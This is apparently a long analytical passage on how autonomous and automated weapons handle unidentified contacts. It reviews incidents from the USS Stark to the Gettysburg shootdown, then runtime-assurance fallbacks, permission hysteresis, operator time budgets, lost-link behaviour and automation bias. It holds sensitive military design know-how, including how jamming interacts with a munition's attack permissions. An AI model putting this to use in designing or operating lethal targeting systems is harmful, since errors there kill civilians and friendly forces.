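### How a label can undo the status

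Weapons tight protects an unknown contact only as long as it remains unknown. If the identification rules classify every aircraft that strays from its route as hostile, a crew under weapons tight may fire on it. A commander can therefore permit fire on contacts that would otherwise be protected without changing the weapons control status. *JP 3-01* says that when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack together, it may be necessary to accept weaker evidence of hostility, and more friendly fire, to stop any attacker from getting through. Anyone checking how an autonomous weapon treats unknown contacts has to look at its criteria for "hostile" as well as its setting for hold, tight or free.

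Labelling a contact a missile changes the rules for firing even more. Permission to fire on enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone more senior, but individual firing units hold it for cruise missiles, drones and ballistic missiles because there is so little time. The rules normally let crews engage a missile as soon as they detect it. Under both weapons tight and weapons free, a unit may also shoot at a missile that directly threatens it, no matter who launched the missile. So if a crew or computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the decision to fire may never reach the senior officer who might have noticed the mistake.

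Some systems, including Patriot batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system, can label contacts automatically. *JP 3-01* says this saves work and time but can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or protection for an enemy mislabelled as friendly.

### Seven incidents

The table lists seven well-documented failures. In five, crews fired on the wrong aircraft, and in the other two, nobody stopped a real attack.

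| Incident | What the sensors showed | Label | Rule | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Stark*, Persian Gulf, 1987 | Iraqi Mirage fighter turning towards the ship | Iraqi, assumed harmless | Self-defence | Tactical action officer | No shot; 37 of the crew died |
| USS *Vincennes*, Persian Gulf, 1988 | Aircraft approaching from a joint civil and military airfield | "Unidentified assumed hostile", then F-14 fighter | Self-defence on signs of hostile intent | Captain | 290 people on an airliner died |
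| Patriot battery, Kuwait, March 2003 | British Tornado returning to base, no IFF reply | Anti-radiation missile | Self-defence | Battery crew | Both airmen died |
| Patriot unit, Iraq, April 2003 | US F/A-18 | Ballistic missile | Missile defence | Patriot crew | The pilot died |
| Flight 752, Tehran, 2020 | Departing airliner, shown on the wrong bearing | Threat | No firing without permission | Launcher operator | 176 people died |
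| Tower 22, Jordan, January 2024 | Unknown object approaching the base | None | Assess contacts and warn the base | Night watch | 3 soldiers died, more than 70 people had wounds |
| USS *Gettysburg*, Red Sea, December 2024 | US F/A-18s returning to their carrier | Unknown, then anti-ship missiles | Missile defence | Captain | One jet lost, its crew ejected; another nearly hit |

Only the object at Tower 22 stayed unrecognized to the end. The *Stark*'s crew identified the aircraft correctly but misjudged what it would do. In the other cases, people or computers gave the contact a definite but wrong label, so a default for unknown contacts no longer applied. The *Vincennes* is a partial exception, because its crew was treating the aircraft as hostile before anyone misidentified it.

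### *Stark* and *Vincennes*

According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a radar aircraft alerted the frigate *Stark* to the approaching Mirage at eight in the evening, about an hour before the attack. The Navy's 1987 investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released under freedom-of-information law, found that the officer in charge of the ship's weapons assumed the jet would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles. The watch prepared to collect data for the report it would have to file about the encounter.

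When the Mirage was thirty miles away, it turned towards the ship. The crew knew such aircraft could carry Exocet missiles, whose range of about 38 nautical miles already put the *Stark* within reach. Less than five minutes later, the first of two Exocets hit. The captain was in his cabin, one weapons post was empty, and the technician for another had left on personal business. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby.

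The aircraft was correctly identified as an Iraqi Mirage, so a better classifier would not have helped. The ship lacked a rule that a known aircraft no longer counts as harmless once it turns towards the ship within missile range. The Phalanx also had a default, set by a switch.

After the attack, the US gave its commanders in the Gulf revised rules, which stressed that a ship did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. The following year, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship, leaving the captain less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

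Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the mistakes of the warship's crew in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). An operator saw a military IFF code and reported an F-14, but the airliner was sending only a civil code. The operator had left the equipment pointed at the area around the airfield, where it may have picked up a different aircraft. Later, a crew member reported that the contact was descending when it was actually climbing.

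Crowe thought none of this decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have fired anyway. In his view, the captain had every right to suspect a link with the gunboats "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." In effect, the crew treated an unknown aircraft as it would have under weapons free.

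There is reason to be cautious about the conclusion that the F-14 label didn't matter. It suited the Navy, because it meant that the errors behind the label didn't matter either. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statements with the investigation's findings. Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The investigation found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly. One officer in the ship's control room suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and that suggestion might have carried more weight if nobody had announced an F-14.

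Crowe also gave little weight to evidence that the aircraft was civil, since an attacker could send a civil code or fly in an air corridor. But such evidence is still useful if airliners show it more often than attackers do. If every airliner sends a civil code and half of attackers do, receiving one doubles the odds that the contact is harmless. If a crew ignores these signs, an airliner can do almost nothing to show it is harmless except answer the radio, which Flight 655 did not do.

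### Aircraft mistaken for missiles

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery's computer classified a Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to respond. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world instead of the threats expected from Iraq. The crew received no friend-or-foe (IFF) reply from the jet. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than neighbouring units did. The board thought that if the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

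Ten days later another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. A task force of the US Defense Science Board later noted that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software, a habit known as automation bias. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so there were millions of chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft, and even a very small error rate was likely to lead to a death.

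The crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake more than twenty years later, but this time people assigned the labels. Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the US carrier group that the cruiser was protecting. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's watch believed all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s approaching the carrier therefore appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles. The crew was reasoning by elimination, which goes wrong in the same way as a classifier with no option for "none of these".

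TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's IFF system had failed repeatedly and that the people on watch did not know it was faulty that night. To see how much such a fault can matter, suppose there are 20 friendly aircraft in the air and one enemy missile, which never replies to IFF. If 95 per cent of friends reply, one friend is silent on average, and a silent contact is as likely to be friend as enemy. If a fault cuts the reply rate to 50 per cent, ten friends are silent on average, and about ten in eleven silent contacts are friendly. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will greatly overestimate the chance that a silent contact is hostile.

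The data link that shared aircraft positions had also been failing, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems too. The investigation still judged the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" given everything he could have known. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. That short summary leaves out the equipment, although the IFF problem affected other ships and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

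### An operator who broke the rule

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew of a mobile air-defence unit had not realigned its system with north after moving. The error was more than 100 degrees, so the airliner appeared to be flying towards Tehran when it was climbing away from the airport. The operator tried to reach a command centre and failed. The unit's procedures did not allow him to fire without getting through, but he fired two missiles.

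Canadian investigators later criticized the Iranian account as incomplete, especially about failures at higher levels. If the account is right about the operator, the unit had a cautious default and a person overrode it. Software that could not launch without a permission code would have held fire. It would still have had the same wrong bearing, and a novelty detector would probably have missed the error because each reading was ordinary for an aircraft on that course.

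### The contact nobody assessed

An enemy drone killed US troops at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan where about 350 were stationed. The next day, AP's *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan was mistaken for a US drone* (2024) reported that US forces may have let the drone pass because an American drone was returning at the same time. Kingston (2024) reported the same explanation for ABC, citing two officials.

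The Army's investigation instead found that a radar screen had shown an unknown object approaching from the south about four minutes before the explosion, according to The Washington Post (2025). Nobody assessed the object as a threat. The friendly American drone played a part mostly as a distraction, because the watch team and its main camera were following it as it landed. Members of the team later recalled two contacts that they had taken for birds or thought too distant to matter.

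The remedy depends on whether a contact was misidentified or nobody looked at it. Better identification friend or foe (IFF) helps against misidentification. For contacts that nobody looks at, the system needs an automatic default, such as an alarm that sounds when an unknown object keeps approaching and no one has labelled it within a minute.

The base could not have shot the drone down under any weapons control status, because it had only electronic jammers. Four months earlier, the regional army command had turned down a request for a weapon that could shoot down drones. But the watch could have told everyone to take cover. A false alarm makes people lose some sleep, so even a small chance of an attack justifies sounding the alarm, at least until alarms become so frequent that people stay in bed. People who consider only whether to fire or hold fire can overlook responses like this, which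 do little harm if the contact is not a threat.

The night crew also reported to an enlisted leader instead of an officer and "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". An autonomous weapon that refers unknown contacts to an operator depends on that operator being attentive and having the authority to decide.

### From human crews to autonomous weapons

People made the final decision in most of these incidents, so they are imperfect evidence about autonomous weapons. Software would not make some of the human errors involved, such as leaving a post or watching the wrong aircraft land. It would also have read the altitude of Flight 655 correctly, since the *Vincennes*'s sensors had recorded it accurately. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, blames that disaster on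 mental overload and suggests that software for combining the data might have prevented it. Work also cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces. Human operators made most of those errors.

Automation looks most useful against lapses of attention, and much less useful where the evidence or the rule is wrong. Software would still have relied on the *Gettysburg*'s faulty IFF, the wrong bearing in Tehran, the overly broad missile criteria in Kuwait and the assumption that an unidentified aircraft flying towards the *Vincennes* was hostile. The Patriot cases are the closest to autonomous weapons, because software supplied the label and the crews mostly accepted it.

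The *Gettysburg* incident is also relevant to Scharre's point about how long a failing system runs before a person can correct it. The ship fired at two jets within about a minute and targeted a third without firing. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but Air Force Times reports that the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. A battery firing automatically could have attacked all three jets in that time.

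Work describes how American designers dealt with this in autonomous weapons that search for their own targets. They relied on matching against a target library, which amounts to a permanent weapons-tight setting, and limited the search area and time. Even so, the Pentagon never fielded the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, one of these weapons, because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. People supervise the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis, and US policy exempts some such defensive systems from the special review that other autonomous weapons need.

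### Restraint leaves few records

On 2 July 1988, the day before the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, another American ship, the *Halsey*, warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening, and neither side fired. The encounter takes up one sentence in Crowe's endorsement, and it probably appears there only because of the shootdown the next day.

Investigations usually follow deaths or lost aircraft, so they provide little evidence of how often a default works. Suppose crews in some region wrongly shoot down one aircraft in a year. If they met 5,000 unidentified aircraft that year, they made that mistake in 0.02 per cent of cases. If they met 50, the rate was 2 per cent. The investigation could read the same in both cases. Investigations also miss mistakes that cause no deaths or losses, such as when a crew takes an enemy drone for a bird and the drone flies home after taking photographs.

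This makes it easy to overcorrect. The deaths aboard the *Stark* were a strong argument for firing sooner, while the encounters in which patience had worked left little evidence in its favour. To compare defaults properly, a navy would have to log every unidentified contact, including those that flew past without incident, and record its label, the status in force and what it turned out to be.

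## Fallback behaviours between holding fire and firing

The night watch at Tower 22 had nothing that could shoot down a drone, but it could have told people to take cover. An autonomous weapon also usually has options besides firing and holding fire. Designers can give it several *fallbacks*, which are simpler, pre-planned behaviours that take over when the system's normal operation can no longer be trusted.

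### What else a weapon can do

The table lists what the loitering munition could do about the unfamiliar truck.

| Response | What it can achieve | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tracking the truck | Keeps later options open | Fuel, and sensor time for other objects |
| Fly lower or look from another side | May identify the truck | Exposure to ground fire; may alert a radar crew |
| Move to a better position | Puts a later attack or crash further from homes | Fuel; the truck may drop out of sight |
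| Circle at a distance | Gives the radio link time to return | Fuel; a real radar can go on guiding missiles |
| Report the position | Lets people or other sensors look | Needs a link; the transmission can reveal the munition |
| Warn people nearby | Civilians can leave or identify themselves | The enemy can leave too |
| Ask an operator | Adds knowledge that the software lacks | Needs a link, time and someone's attention |
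| Return or divert | Ends the danger from the munition | The target, if it is one, survives |

With twenty minutes of fuel and a 200-second flight to an empty field where it can crash, the munition can spend 1,000 seconds on the truck. At 50 metres per second, a circle with a radius of 500 metres takes 63 seconds, so the munition can circle the truck about 15 times. Every low pass or detour leaves time for fewer circles.

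Most of these responses are reversible, which makes them easier to leave to software. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, suggests in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a weapon could gather data or reposition by itself, but a person would have to authorize any strike that risks irreversible harm. He also warns that checking each step separately can miss where the sequence is leading. For example, flying lower, following a truck and turning towards it are each harmless alone, but an attack can begin with that sequence.

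A novelty flag does not determine the right response. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, notes that uncertainty estimates can indicate that a system may be unreliable but not what it should do instead. Hodge and colleagues therefore include the response to a monitor's alerts in the deployment plan that developers write.

Even "hold" needs a definition. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV-UGV Cooperative Systems* (2026) describes a drone and a ground robot that align their headings by camera. The software issues a new heading only if the target fills enough of the image and recent predictions agree. Otherwise it holds, which in the original version meant repeating the last command indefinitely. The revised version lets the command change gradually while the evidence is weak. For a munition in its final dive, repeating the last steering command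 would continue the attack.

### How runtime assurance works

Aviation engineers have a general method, called *runtime assurance*, for switching to a fallback. A simple program monitors a complicated one and overrules it when necessary, so engineers don't have to prove in advance that the complicated program always behaves well. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the basic design, known as *Simplex*, to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. Lui Sha applied it to aircraft in 2001 and called the idea "using simplicity to control complexity".

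Sorting a list shows why this can work. Suppose a new sorting program is fast but unverified. A short checking program can confirm that the output is in order and that no item is missing. If the check fails, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, however bad the new program is, because checking a sorted list is much easier than producing one.

For aircraft, the main guidance is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. ASTM is a standards organization, and it wrote this standard mainly for civil drones. The design works like this:

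1. An *input manager* checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values.
2. A *complex function*, such as a neural network, produces a steering command.
3. A *safety monitor* checks that command, or the aircraft's behaviour, against a trigger threshold that lies inside the hard limits.
4. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor has a switch take commands from a *recovery function* instead. This is a program that engineers have verified to the required standard.
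5. The recovery function keeps the aircraft inside the hard limits. The monitor may give control back once the complex function behaves acceptably again.

If the recovery function can't restore normal operation, it stays in control. If the aircraft crosses a hard limit anyway, the runtime assurance has failed.

The gap between the threshold and the hard limit has to be large enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a munition must not cross a line in front of a village. It flies straight at the line with speed *v*, needs *t* seconds to detect the problem and begin turning, banks at an angle *φ*, and has a navigation error of up to *e*. With *g* for the acceleration of gravity, it must begin its response at a distance of at least

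$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi} + e$$

A munition flying at 50 metres per second travels 100 metres during a two-second delay and needs another 255 metres to turn at a 45-degree bank. With 100 metres allowed for error, the monitor must act 455 metres before the line. If it waited until the munition reached the line, it would be too late to prevent a crossing.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the general problem with a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it is no longer safe. Let $C_A$ be the set of states that break no limit, and let $\phi(t;x)$ be the state that a system reaches *t* seconds after the fallback takes over in state *x*. The safe states are then

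$$C_S = \{\,x : \phi(t;x) \in C_A \;\text{ for all } t \ge 0\,\}$$

The condition "for all *t*" means that a fallback must stay safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues list circling as a safe fallback for fixed-wing aircraft, but a munition can circle only until its fuel runs out, so it needs another fallback to follow, such as diverting to the field.

The best-known runtime assurance system stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. As the instructor called for the third time, the software rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

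The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Operators might also switch off a monitor that often cancelled good attacks.

Newer systems take over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. In simplified form, the aircraft follows

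$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

where *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft nears the edge of its safe region. The jet stayed within its limits on altitude, area and acceleration even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Blending suits steering, where a slightly gentler turn makes sense. It doesn't suit the decision to fire, because there is no such thing as 30 per cent of a shot.

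### Someone has to know a safe action

The F-16 system works because pulling up is nearly always right when the ground is close. In general, runtime assurance covers a situation only if a monitor can detect the trouble there and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM writes this as

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{RF}_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{M}_j}\Big)$$

Here $D_{\text{RF}_i}$ is the set of situations that recovery function *i* can handle, and $D_{\text{M}_j}$ is the set in which monitor *j* reliably detects misbehaviour. The standard provides no guarantee outside the overlap of these two sets.

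A monitor that triggers a recovery function is well suited to keeping a drone from crossing a line in front of a village, because position is easy to check and turning away is safe. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo drone in which the system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, before it can pass over populated ground. An unfamiliar truck is harder to handle. Diverting to an empty field is a good recovery function, but the monitor would have to be a novelty detector, and those miss some unfamiliar objects. Checking a target's identity is also about as hard as identifying it in the first place, unlike checking that a list is sorted, which is easier than sorting it.

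A ship's gun facing an unidentified object has no safe recovery function, because both firing and holding fire can kill. Nagarajan and colleagues tell designers to fill such gaps with new monitors and recovery functions, or to disallow operation in those conditions. A civil regulator can disallow operation by keeping a drone on the ground, but switching off a ship's gun does not stop an incoming missile.

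Most existing monitors also protect the vehicle itself. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier designs focus on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is possible, and adds checks on whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. The usual checks could keep a munition from crashing into a hillside without stopping it from striking the television crew's van.

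*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) points out that when one drone ends its flight or circles under F3269, the rest of the swarm does not learn why. The paper proposes sharing data on each drone's health so that the group can replan. A swarm of munitions would also need to share data on objects it had failed to recognize. If ten munitions pass over the truck in turn, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a radar, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

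### Losing and regaining permission to fire

A weapon can keep some of its functions when its evidence weakens. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a graded scheme in which crossing a hard threshold narrows the actions a system may take, repeated breaches trigger a more conservative policy, and lasting high risk requires a person's authorization. A weapon's *permission state* is the set of actions its software may take at a given moment without new human input. For example, a munition might be permitted to navigate, track and report, but not to attack.

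In another 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli gives a rule for withdrawing and restoring a weapon's permission to attack: "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Suppose jamming degrades a munition's navigation and sensor picture, and the software correctly withdraws permission. Then the target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software restores permission as soon as the readings improve, an enemy who controls the interference also controls when the munition may attack.

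Oktenli gives no thresholds, because a missile defence and a munition near civilians need different ones. Suppose a munition loses permission to attack when its track confidence falls below 0.80 and regains it only after ten seconds above 0.95. The table compares this rule with a single threshold of 0.80.

| Time (seconds) | Track confidence | Single threshold: may attack? | Separate recovery rule: may attack? |
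|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.78 | No | No |
| 4 | 0.83 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.79 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.82 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 0.76 | No | No |
| 12 | 0.96 | Yes | No, ten-second clock starts |
| 14 | 0.97 | Yes | No |
| 16 | 0.93 | Yes | No, clock resets |
| 18 | 0.96 | Yes | No, clock starts again |
| 20 to 26 | 0.96 to 0.98 | Yes | No |
| 28 | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |

With the single threshold, permission changes six times in 12 seconds, which Oktenli calls *permission flapping*. An attack could begin at second 4 because of one reading of 0.83 between two bad ones. With the separate recovery rule, permission changes only twice. Engineers call such a gap between the switching-off and switching-on points *hysteresis*. Thermostats use it to keep a heater from repeatedly switching on and off. In runtime assurance, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which return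 control as soon as the violation ends, from *latched* ones, which wait for a separate release condition.

The waiting period filters out readings that are high only by chance. If interference produced a reading above 0.95 by chance 30 per cent of the time, six in a row would occur only about once in 1,400 tries. But this assumes that the readings are independent. A good decoy can score 0.97 every time, so ten seconds of high readings are no better than one second at ruling it out. This is a reason to use the other evidence Oktenli suggests for recovery, such as independent corroboration and fresh input from an operator.

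He also wants to tie a restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the munition regains permission while tracking one truck and then switches to another, it should have to qualify for permission again. The same applies if its navigation solution or software version changes before it fires.

These proposals have had little practical testing so far. In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a funding proposal to the US defence research agency DARPA, Oktenli states that no fielded system adjusts a weapon's authority in proportion to such evidence. He lists 13 simulations of his own and four provisional patents, so he has a stake in the idea.

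### Would jamming protect the enemy?

One objection is that an enemy who knows that poor data reduces a weapon's permissions will jam it continuously and create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that leaving the permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming and only lets the weapon attack on worse evidence.

His remedy is to plan a *degraded-mode floor*, a minimum set of actions the munition may still take. It might keep navigating, tracking and relaying data. It might even keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but need outside confirmation for others. A radar transmitting in the open could be in the first group, and a truck of unknown type in the second.

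This makes the sanctuary smaller but doesn't remove it. A slow recovery rule can even reduce the amount of jamming needed to prevent an attack. In the example above, a jammer that disrupts the track for one second in every ten keeps permission to attack off permanently, because the clock never reaches ten seconds. With a single threshold, the same jammer would remove permission only about a tenth of the time. Oktenli warns that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, and uses this to argue against restoring permission too quickly, but it is also a reason not to restore it too slowly.

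How much a sanctuary matters depends on what is inside it. If it protects a radar that aircraft can avoid, the military loss may be small compared with the risk of killing a television crew. But a ship's gun may have only 13 seconds to open fire on a missile. A ten-second recovery period would use up most of that time, so the enemy might only have to jam the system once.

### Is there time to ask an operator?

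The system can ask an operator, who may have information the software lacks, such as a report that a television crew is filming nearby, but the operator has to answer in time. Under US policy, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its set limits must either end it or ask the operator. ASTM also allows a human to serve as the recovery function.

The table gives illustrative time budgets. The gun detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, and has to open fire before the missile is within 2 kilometres. The munition has 1,000 seconds of spare fuel, as in the example above.

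| Step | Ship's gun | Munition over the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Operator notices the request | 3 s | 30 s |
| Operator studies the sensor picture | 5 s | 60 s |
| Operator checks with another source | 10 s | 300 s |
| Operator decides and sends the answer | 2 s | 10 s |
| Total | 20 s | 400 s |
| Time available | 13 s | 1,000 s |

The munition's operator has time to spare, but the ship's operator answers seven seconds too late. Skipping the check with another source would cut the total time to 10 seconds, but the operator would then be looking at much the same data that the software failed to recognize, so an answer that arrives in time may add very little.

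*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software for defence, treats this as a legal constraint as well as an engineering one. It calls for operators to be able to intervene or abort in time to affect the operation. For the gun, people may therefore have to make the useful decisions earlier, for example by keeping friendly aircraft out of the sector it covers.

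Requests also form queues. In the earlier example, 1,000 contacts produced about 59 flags. If the contacts arrive over eight hours and each flag takes 400 seconds, one operator needs six and a half hours to deal with the flags, which is just about possible if they don't come in bunches. The best combination in *Open Horizons* would produce 382 flags, which would take 42 hours of work and need at least six operators.

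*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a written contract for high-risk AI systems. For each proposed action, the system allows it, requires a review or denies it. The contract also specifies who is accountable, who is responsible for the safe fallback, the deadline for a response, and capacity measures such as queue length and the reviewers' workload.

The system also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. A weapon that attacks unless an operator objects treats silence as approval. Oktenli argues that any action such a weapon completes before a person could intervene was in practice taken without authority. He proposes that the system wait a limited time for authorization before a high-stakes action and abort if none arrives. That is a sound default for the munition, but for the ship's gun it amounts to holding fire, with the dangers that brings.

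### When the link fails

*Lost link* is a loss of communication between a system and its operator. Many consumer drones respond by flying back to where they took off, or by hovering or landing if the owner has chosen that instead. Large military drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fly a preset route while the crew tries to reconnect.

Even these defaults can fail. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper over Afghanistan. The aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, and a crewed jet shot it down over a remote area.

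One-way attack drones may be unable to return home, and developers increasingly use autonomy to finish the mission. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes two kinds of "last mile" autonomy. In the first, the system carries out the final selection and attack within narrow settings that people have already chosen. The second is held in reserve for when jamming cuts the link to the operator, so the same drone may work under human control most of the time.

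On many small attack drones in Ukraine, the pilot picks a target on the video screen and locks the drone's software onto it. If jamming then cuts the link, machine vision keeps the drone flying towards that target. Because a person chose the target, the drone is closer to a homing missile than to a weapon that searches for its own targets. An earlier version of the US directive made a similar distinction for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms.

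The pilot's choice becomes less reliable with time, however. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in every ten seconds that a civilian comes too close to the target. If the drone loses its link 500 metres out and flies at 25 metres per second, it arrives 20 seconds later, and the chance that a civilian has come too close is about 2 per cent. If it follows the target for 20 minutes instead, the chance is 70 per cent. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, lists a mission's duration and geographic extent among 13 categories of risk, because either can invalidate the assessment that people made before the mission began. An operator's approval could therefore expire after a set time.

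A drone may also lose its visual lock after losing its link. If the target drives behind a barn and a similar vehicle comes out the other side, the software has to determine whether it is the same one. Continuing to the chosen target is a clear default only while the software can still identify it. Otherwise, the drone needs another fallback, such as flying into open ground. If it instead looks for the nearest similar vehicle, it has started selecting targets itself.

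### Automation bias

An operator with plenty of time and a working link can still be a poor safeguard. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. It causes errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice that deserves trust.

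*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on this. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The description of the adviser varied, so some participants thought it was highly competent and others did not.

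People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected whether people changed their answers. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse by giving them confidence in the system before they understand how it fails.

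*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the task with future US Army officers. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory West Point course in May 2025, 236 completed the survey. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference but cannot prove it.

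Both studies tested people under fairly easy conditions. Participants identified the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas an operator often sees the software's label first. The cadets were in no danger and took a median of 12 minutes to complete a survey for a small course bonus. More than half of those invited did not complete it. The results give some hope for training, but little information about how a tired crew would act with 13 seconds to decide.

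Reliable software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose software wrongly proposes ten attacks, and an operator catches 80 per cent of the mistakes in the proposals they examine carefully. If the operator examines all ten this way, two wrongful attacks go ahead. If long experience of good advice leads the operator to approve six without checking them, about seven go ahead.

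The 1988 shootdown of Flight 655 shows that rejecting correct information from a machine can also kill. Kahn and colleagues write that the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation supports only the narrower claim that the ship's sensors correctly recorded the aircraft climbing.

The wording of a request may matter as much as the operator's training. "Possible air-defence radar, 63 per cent. Approve?" encourages the operator to agree. Asking the operator to identify the object from the image before showing the software's guess at least produces an independent opinion, as in the experiments. This takes longer, so it suits the munition better than the gun. It also won't catch confident misclassifications if the weapon refers only flagged objects to the operator.

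### Strong human control as the default

Some scholars of law and ethics would still make strong human control the default for all weapons. They use a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it |
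| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Level 3 might be enough for a target that people had already chosen during planning, since the operator would only have to confirm that nothing had changed. Level 4 might be acceptable for defences that fire only at objects such as incoming shells and missiles. Level 5 would generally not be allowed, unless the area and time were so restricted that people had in effect chosen the targets. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in swarms would be a reason for more human control, because it makes the weapon harder to predict.

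The argument for human control applies even if software has the better overall record. Software makes different kinds of mistakes from people, including some that a person would notice at once, so a person can still prevent disasters. A court must also be able to hold someone responsible. On this view, respect for human dignity also requires a person to make any decision to kill.

For the unfamiliar truck, this is a good default as long as the link works. An operator at level 2 chooses among targets instead of approving one, which may also reduce automation bias. If jamming cuts the link, a munition at level 1 or 2 has no permission to attack, so it can only wait, divert or crash somewhere safe. Accepting this default therefore means accepting that an enemy can protect some areas from attack by jamming.

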